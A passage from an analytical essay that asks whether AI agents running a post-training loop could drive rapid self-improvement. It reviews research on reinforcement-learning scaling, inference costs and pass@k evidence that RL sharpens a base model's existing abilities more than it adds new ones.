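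The precision result makes a self-improvement loop more plausible. An apparent limit of the model came from a numerical fault, in which the programs that generated answers and the programs that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities. AI agents could find other faults of this kind, and fixing them would raise the plateau without more hardware. But the ScaleRL tests suggest that such gains run out once the training recipe is sound. Better training data could then start a new curve, since each curve describes one model trained on one set of problems.

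The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the base model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning to train checkpoints of four sizes to solve puzzles. The better a model had learned to predict moves in pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The team saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

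Most of the chess runs were too short to show a plateau, but for the one model size that allowed an estimate, pretraining performance also predicted the plateau. A post-training loop can't change the amount or quality of pretraining. For a developer who can divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues found that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from 5% to 32% in one of their smallest models. Even at 32%, most of the compute still belonged in pretraining.

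A plateau can be hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted the results with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. When the team extended training to step 350, almost doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model.

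Even without a plateau, a straight line of this kind would be too slow for an explosion, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much total compute. If the first gain takes a week on a fixed stock of chips, the second brings the total to ten weeks and the third to nearly two years. For the loop to keep accelerating, the agents would have to find better recipes, tasks and data much faster than that.

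### Is the gain mostly longer thinking?

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which means much of the extra compute is needed each time someone uses the model. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model that Ord assumes it started from. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher on hard mathematics problems. Ord attributes 6 of those points to better answers at the same length and 28 to reasoning up to 30 times as long.

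Ord also argues that improving scores through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) retraces the calculation, which starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME mathematics competition, using 100 times more compute at the time of use raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

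Sparse feedback may be part of the reason. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may get only one reward for a very long answer. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining.

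If Ord is right, compute limits the thinking in a post-training loop as well as the experiments. If an AI researcher needs 30 times as many tokens for each task, the same chips can do only one thirtieth as many tasks. The loop's total research effort grows only if the gain in quality outweighs this loss.

Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, though it accepts that longer thinking can often improve results with less compute on tasks that a model can already solve. It considers the evidence on scaling limited because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its chart. It also notes that ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply with compute as an older method.

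Epoch AI also expects the running costs to fall. The cost of reaching a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December.

Part of this decline came from cheaper chips and smaller models, which a post-training loop doesn't get. The loop can still shorten the model's reasoning, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

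### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Small experiments help only if their results hold at full scale. Khatri and colleagues warn that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with more. Small batches and short answers both performed better at first and then fell behind, so an agent that compared only short runs would choose the wrong settings. To predict results at 16,000 GPU-hours, the team typically fitted curves to results up to 8,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 of each run because including them made the curves less reliable.

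A large company could run many tests of that size. For example, 100,000 chips supply 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, enough for 300 tests of 8,000 GPU-hours each on an 8-billion-parameter model. If a test on a model a hundred times larger needed a hundred times as many GPU-hours, the same chips could run only three a day, too few for a loop with millions of AI researchers.

Testing on a smaller model saves compute but has another weakness, because the small model is a different base and results from it may not hold for a larger one. The ScaleRL recipe did carry over from the 8-billion-parameter model to a much larger one, and its curve still predicted the results. But higher precision helped the large model, although it had made little difference to the small one under that recipe.

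Other results transfer less well. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size on the same mathematics problems, and many of the models' scores in other subjects moved in opposite directions. The researchers' forecasts within a single run were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. AI research is more like coding and planning than competition mathematics, so forecasts of research ability may be unreliable too.

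Small runs can expose bugs, eliminate bad ideas and test new practice tasks, but choosing between two promising recipes takes runs long enough to show where each one's performance levels off. Post-training seems to fall between the two cases that Whitfill and Wu modelled, because many useful experiments can be far smaller than a frontier training run but some of the decisive ones can't. A post-training loop would still reach the compute limit, though probably later than research on pretraining would.

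### How much time does skipping pretraining save?

A post-training loop avoids the three-month wait for each new base model. Forethought's essay on retraining estimates how much such waits would slow an explosion. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it must double about six times, because developers use one doubling of training efficiency to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. Retraining would slow a very fast explosion by a larger proportion. If one software doubling would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the number to two.

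This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while a training run still lasts 100 days. In a typical case, the explosion took 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. With 30-day training runs, it took 10 months with retraining and 5 months without it.

The 5-month figure is calculated as if every improvement took effect immediately. Forethought considers this assumption appropriate for better prompts and tools, and "perhaps" for fine-tuning. But a large reinforcement learning run takes time. If it uses as much compute as pretraining and runs at the same speed on the same chips, skipping pretraining saves only half the training time. The loop could save more time by continuing from its latest checkpoint each round, as the agents in the *Athanor* campaign did,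 instead of repeating all the post-training from the base model.

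## What do pass@k comparisons show about RL and the base model?

AI agents can iterate on post-training quickly and still achieve little if the base model leaves them no room to improve it. To estimate that room, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If reinforcement learning (RL) only makes the model more reliable on those problems, the agents could not get it to solve others through RL.

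The best-known evidence for such a limit comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a Tsinghua University study by Yue, Chen and colleagues. It appeared in April 2025, with a revision that November, and was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### How pass@k works

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

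pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary score and measures reliability. Pass@256 gives almost full credit for a problem that the model solves only one time in fifty, so it comes closer to measuring which problems are within the model's reach. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so the choice of k only sets a threshold for what counts as within reach.

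Take two problems, each of which the base model solves with probability 0.02. After RL, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.0005. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 36 | 52% | 51% |
| 256 | 99% | 56% |

The ordinary score has risen more than twentyfold, but the model now rarely solves the second problem. It would need about 9,200 attempts for a 99% chance of solving it. This would also hurt the next round of a loop, because the model learns nothing from RLVR on a problem where every rollout fails. With sixteen rollouts, the chance of at least one success on the second problem falls from 28% for the base model to 0.8% after training.

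Training on one problem can make a model worse at another because both depend on the same weights. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, but after training all 16 answers used the same one. If training favours an approach that works on most of the training problems, a problem that needs a different approach can become harder to solve.

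In practice nobody knows p, so researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 0.5.

### The crossing curves

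Yue and colleagues compared Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, before and after RL. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the RL-trained models were public, and their developers had used GRPO or close variants of it. Both versions of each model got the same prompts and used a sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) of 0.6. The team usually drew 128, 256 or 1,024 answers per problem, with the largest numbers for hard competition problems.

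In all three areas, the trained model led at k = 1, but the base model caught up as k grew and then usually overtook it. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

One training run shows the two measures moving apart. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others:

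| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps, which lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised the held-out score by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. But at 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems almost 29 times. Some of the later loss of coverage may come from training on so few problems so many times, which a well-run loop would avoid.

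The averages could hide problems that only the trained model solved, so the team also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

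After RL, the model almost always solved many problems that it had previously solved only occasionally, which explains the higher average scores. RL also increased the number of problems that the model never solved.

### Did the base model really solve the problems?

A model given a thousand attempts at a problem can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

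To deal with guessing, Yue and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right that way. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 AIME problems looked much the same. The team then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the models solved less than 5% of the time on average. The base model had at least one valid solution to five out of six problems, leaving aside a seventh, ambiguous case, and the trained model had at least one for four out of six. On hard image problems, each model had a valid solution to seven out of eight. Guessing was a smaller concern in programming, where the code had to pass every test.

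These checks make guessing an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but they cover few problems and depend on judgement. In one base-model answer that the paper prints as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final equation, which is sound, still gives the right answer, 73.

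The team also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new. For this it used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. A text full of steps that the base model rarely takes would have a high perplexity under that model.

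Yue and colleagues took 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to give. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce these lines of reasoning. But two problems are weak evidence for such a general claim. Perplexity is also an average over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can have low perplexity even if a few tokens at a decisive step were improbable.

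### Better algorithms and stronger teachers

Existing RL falls far short of the base model's pass@256, if that is the target for first-attempt accuracy. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). The base model solved 69.1% of the held-out Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts, while the trained models solved between 23.8% and 28.1% on the first attempt. The gap was more than 40 points for every algorithm and varied little between them.

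Coverage hardly changed in this comparison. The six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on pass@256, and three of them were slightly above the base model. RL therefore does not inevitably cause the large losses seen in the long GRPO run, but none of the algorithms clearly expanded coverage.

Two simple remedies for the loss of variety each improved coverage a little. One used 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, and the other raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The base model still had higher coverage at large k.

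DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made by distillation, which here meant training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's throughout, unlike the curve of a version trained with RL. The small network could therefore learn abilities that its own samples had not revealed. The training signal limited RL in this case because it came only from the model's own attempts.

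Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions maintained or increased coverage on all six test sets, while RL with DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the RL model led on the first attempt, by 40.8% to 36.0%, but the fine-tuned model led after 256 attempts, by 66.9% to 55.2%.

A loop at the frontier has no stronger model to supply such solutions, so it can't count on these gains.

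### The ceiling argument

Applied to a post-training loop, these findings suggest the following argument:

1. Without an outside teacher, a loop improves its model by rewarding or imitating the model's own successful answers.
2. Such training changes how often the model gives answers that the base model can already produce, but doesn't bring new problems within reach.
3. This remains true in every round, because every model in the loop descends from the same base.
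4. Therefore, however good the AI researchers become, the loop's pass@1 can approach the base model's pass@k at large k but can't pass it.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Yue and colleagues support only for the methods they tested. They assess RLVR as the open-source community currently practices it and don't claim that RL must always be limited in this way. A preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a commercial reasoning model trained purely with RLVR, gave the same result, which makes it less likely that the pattern is confined to weak models.

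They compare RL on language models with AlphaGo, which used RL to find Go moves no human expert would have expected. By their count, a language model has about 10^10,000 possible outputs to search, compared with 10^768 possibilities in Go. Random search would almost never find an output that gets a reward, so RL has to start from a pretrained model that already produces sensible text. This also keeps the search close to what the model already tends to write, because most answers far from that are nonsense and get no reward.

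Yue and colleagues suggest several ways to get past the limit. Developers could train on more varied tasks, build on promising earlier attempts instead of sampling each answer from scratch, reward intermediate steps, and let the model use tools and learn from the results. AI agents in a post-training loop could work on all of these without changing the base model. The ceiling argument therefore assumes that the agents won't find a much better form of RL, even though they would be looking for one.

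Even if the argument is right, the ceiling may be well above current performance. In the Omni-MATH experiment, a loop that reached the base model's pass@256 would raise the first-attempt score from 28% to 69%.

We can roughly convert this headroom into the growth model's software doublings. Suppose the base model solves a task once in 256 attempts, and a program can check each attempt using little compute. Training the model to succeed every time would cut the compute needed per solution by a factor of 256, or eight doublings, if the answers stayed the same length. The saving would be smaller on tasks that the base model already solves more often. In the earlier calculation, matching three years of AI progress took 24 doublings. To get all 24 from better reliability, the loop would have to start from tasks that the base model solves once in about 17 million attempts.

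This count is too low for tasks where answers are hard to check. If nobody can pick out the one good answer among 256, the base model's occasional success is of little use, and making the model reliable is worth much more than eight doublings. But RLVR requires checking answers during training, so it can't be applied directly to those tasks.

### Newer evidence for sharpening

Wu and colleagues tested the second premise with many more attempts, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics. They compared eight pairs of models before and after RL and counted the questions that each solved at least once. In every pair, RL lost more questions than it gained. Five of the pairs were:

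| Model after RL | Solved by both | Gained through RL | Lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

The larger models lose little coverage after RL, so the evidence that RL rarely adds coverage is stronger than the evidence that it removes much. The claim that RL rarely adds coverage fits the OLMo model less well, since about a tenth of the questions it solved after RL were ones it hadn't solved before.

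Gains in reliability could still be very large. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern for factual questions. Models trained with RL clearly outperformed their starting models at up to 64 attempts, but the lead shrank as attempts approached 256. Training seems to have made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they had already stored.

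Many current models have already learned to reason at length before RL begins, often by distillation. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 public RL models with starting models that could already reason this way, using physics and mathematics problems. It divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain came from getting more of the finished answers right. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set.

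Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. Yang found that only five were real gains. For 121 of the problems, Yang gave the starting models 56 more attempts, and they solved 87. However, the definition of a new problem is strict because the starting model must have finished all eight attempts. Including problems on which it sometimes ran out of tokens would raise the figure for one RL model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points.

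These studies cover only answers. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also looked for changes inside the network. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, taken every 200 steps from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RL training. The task was GSM8K, the set of school maths problems described earlier.

First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over the run. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the model gained reliability without losing coverage. The coverage test used 128 problems, so the rise in pass@256 is about three problems.

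For the internal test, Bangera and Gupta took problems the model had solved correctly and planted a mistake in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an arithmetic operation or changing the size of a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to detect the mistake from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If RL had taught the model to represent errors more clearly, the classifier should have done better at later checkpoints.

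It did not. Its score for the added-3 mistake stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the variation was within the margin of error. Scores for the other two mistakes were similarly flat. To check that the method could detect a change, the researchers trained another classifier to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 on activations at the final answer but was near chance at the reasoning steps.

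Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed which answers the model gave but not how it processed arithmetic errors internally. This fits the sharpening view but is weak evidence for a general ceiling. The run improved accuracy by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little new skill to find. The first checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RL, so they never measured the model before RL and could have missed an early change.

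In the largest of these experiments, Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe an initial phase of discovery, in which training makes dormant abilities accessible, followed by a long phase of sharpening.

Coverage did grow, which contradicts the strict form of the second premise. But the growth stopped long before training did, which suggests a limit. Base model size also mattered a lot. The trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a model about a tenth of the size reached 71.7% after 5,200. Tang and colleagues go further and call pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound", but they didn't test this, for example by removing a concept from the pretraining data and checking whether RL could recover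 it.

Results also vary with the task and the checkpoint RL starts from. Cheng and colleagues most often saw pass@1 rise while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle the base model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when RL followed supervised fine-tuning, but RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

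## Does a fall in pass@k prove that RL taught nothing new?

A fall in pass@k shows only the net change in how many problems the model solves. Suppose a base model solves 700 of 1,000 problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solves 650. The trained model may fail on 50 problems that the base model solved and solve no new ones, or it may fail on 150 and solve 100 new ones. The ceiling argument holds only in something like the first case, because its second premise is that RL brings no new problems within reach.

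Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, counted gains and losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on about 7,500 competition problems, then tested it on 976 others with 256 attempts each. The base model had solved 711 of these at least once and failed on 265. The trained model gained 38 and lost 152:

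| Correct answers from the model that solved the problem | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Some of these changes are noise. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing all of any given 256, so the problem can enter or leave the solved set even if the model hasn't changed. A single success by one model and none by the other is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Yuan and colleagues calculate that five successes would all fall on one side by chance 3% of the time.

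Only three of the gains pass that test, compared with 32 of the losses. Gains were more common early in training. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 originally unsolved problems, though again only three had five or more correct answers. The run probably did enable the model to solve a few new problems, but the evidence that it lost the ability to solve others is much stronger.

### Training for too long

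Why would losses outnumber gains? Yuan and colleagues blame what they call overtraining. Their training run gave each problem eight rollouts. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10^−15

This is so close to 1 that further training on the problem can't noticeably raise it. Training can still make the model favour fewer approaches, which may leave it unable to solve other problems. Even in the first epoch, most updates went to problems with at least one correct rollout. By the end, problems with seven or eight correct rollouts made up 64% of the training, up from 16%.

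The averages on two of the harder test sets, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, show when the damage happened:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs produced nearly all the improvement in pass@1 and lowered coverage by 4.5 points. Coverage fell by another 4.6 points over the last 15 epochs. A well-run loop would have stopped after the first five, but that would have avoided only about half of the loss.

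In another experiment, the team updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. The model would learn nothing from these with GRPO, so the team used a method that penalises wrong answers directly. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder test sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

This result doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Eight failures in a row are common even on problems a model can already solve. If a problem has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, all eight rollouts will still fail 87% of the time. Much of the improvement may have come from problems like these.

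The team then designed a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those with four or more successes in eight attempts. It raised pass@1 by 9 to 13 points on three test sets while keeping pass@256 within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose by 10 points, which is only three of the 30 problems. The trade-off was a pass@1 about two points below the best competing method's on the larger test sets. There was only one training run per method, so small differences mean little. Still, the experiment suggests that better training can avoid most of the loss of coverage, though it offers much less evidence that training can increase coverage.

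### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses may also inflate the base model's pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a self-training method, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason. The trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128 on four mathematics tests with open answers, but lost its lead at k = 4 on a general reasoning test.

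Open answers reduce guessing but don't eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024 about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480.

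To exclude such cases, they count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but c counts only attempts that pass both tests. If four of 256 attempts reach the right answer, all through faulty reasoning, pass@256 is 1 and CoT-Pass@256 is 0.

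A smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each solution three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three, and read some of the disputed cases themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RL on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

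The lead varies by benchmark. It was small on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23 sets, where the base model could reason correctly given enough attempts, and absent on Minerva, which has many physics problems. Another model, which had learned to reason by distillation before RL, showed no clear lead on AIME at large k even under the stricter measure. In programming, where test cases make guessing hard, RL did extend the coverage of two distilled models.

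The judge could be more lenient towards the trained model's tidier solutions, and checking some cases by hand can't rule that out. The measure also rejects solutions with a sound approach but an arithmetic slip, even though these might show that the base model has the skill. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to hard problems, they found valid solutions to most of them. But they checked only a handful of problems, so the AIME result remains a serious challenge to the claim that RL adds no coverage.

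Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does 10% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.26. Before rescaling, GRPO gives sound reasoning an average score of +0.64 and faulty reasoning −0.16, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This works only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time. Their theorem therefore describes sharpening, though what the model learns on one problem could still help with another.

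The training signal also runs out early. When the team repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of its training problems correctly almost every time, but on a typical problem of this kind, about 30% of the correct answers still contained faulty reasoning. GRPO can't remove the remaining errors once every rollout earns the reward, so a loop would need a better verifier to continue.

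### Which problems does training lose?

If RL mainly damages one kind of problem, a loop could protect those problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, divides problems into four classes by how often the base model solves them:

| Class | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 60% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% |
| Boundary | About 0.2% to 10% |
| Out of reach | Below about 0.2% |

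Zhou expected most of the loss to fall on boundary problems. If the model solves such a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, but updates on other problems keep changing the shared weights, so the model can lose the rare correct approach before training ever rewards it.

In three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@256 on the test set barely moved, from 69.1% to 68.3%. On the boundary problems in a separate set of 3,000, it fell by 39 points. Zhou then changed the training to apply the usual update only to problems the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts. On other problems, training penalised the model for drifting from the base model. With this change, pass@256 on the boundary problems no longer fell, overall pass@256 rose to 73.0%, and pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 29.0%.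 Neither version of the training made progress on out-of-reach problems.

The size of the boundary loss is doubtful. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems across all four classes, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing. The work also covers just one model family and two sets of math problems.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found a less uniform pattern. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one problem 105 times and the other not at all. The base model's correct answers to the second problem weren't especially rare, and its 11% success rate would put the problem just outside Zhou's boundary class.

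In the two models with a clear loss, Yang traced the loss to 33 of 1,060 problems (3%), which the base model had solved at least once and the trained model never solved. More than half of the trained model's answers to these problems were the same wrong answer, and it hadn't run out of tokens. When Yang took nine such problems for one model and supplied the opening of a correct solution, the model usually still failed, succeeding in only 17% of attempts even with 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to build on. Most other hard problems became easier, so averaging over a whole class of problems can hide both the damage and the improvement.

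*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that such losses can be unavoidable. It proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any increase in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problems. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and the model uses each half of the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. If RL makes it use the first strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%, but its success rate on the problems that need the second strategy falls from 50% to 10%.

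But in this model the AI uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. If it could recognise which strategy each problem needed, it would solve them all on the first attempt. Liu also proves that the loss disappears if each problem has its own mix. Real language models are somewhere in between, since they can vary their strategies with the problem but use the same weights for every problem. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't be evidence that RL is unable to create new ones.

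### How many attempts?

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible answer some probability. Even an untrained network could therefore produce a correct solution to any problem that has one, though if it gave 100,000 tokens equal probability, any particular 100-token solution would have a probability of 10^−500. If training taught something new only when it made an impossible answer possible, pretraining would teach nothing new either.

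The claim that an ability lies "within the base model" therefore means little without a stated number of attempts. Researchers disagree about the right number. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, arguing that larger values reward flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects to large k for a similar reason when few answers are possible. But a small k excludes abilities that training could easily make reliable.

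Whether RL lowers pass@k also depends on how long each attempt can be. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained with RL, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model never caught up within 64 attempts, partly because it ran out of tokens in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for the trained model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model overtook the trained model by a statistically significant margin.

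Yang counted a crossover as established only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing so many. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the results were:

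| Model after RL | Lead over base at k = 1 (points) | Lead over base at k = 128 (points) | Crossover established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

A statistically insignificant change in pass@k doesn't prove that the model kept its coverage. For ProRL with 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts each had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as the apparent one. Adding problems would help more than adding attempts, because the loss depends on a few percent of the problems.

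Yang also trained a small Qwen model with four versions of GRPO and measured coverage up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and stayed behind. The loss was statistically significant for three, but only one met the stricter standard for a crossover. At 4,096 attempts, they trailed by 10 to 17 of the 3,000 problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which needs reference solutions from an outside source, finished 24 problems ahead of the base model. The GRPO losses look persistent but tiny next to the gain on the first attempt, which was 23 percentage points for the version with eight rollouts.

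### What pass@k says about headroom

The base model's pass@k is best treated as a score that a post-training loop could reach without adding any new ability. If some of the base model's successes were guesses, the score reachable this way is lower, but current methods still fall far short of it.

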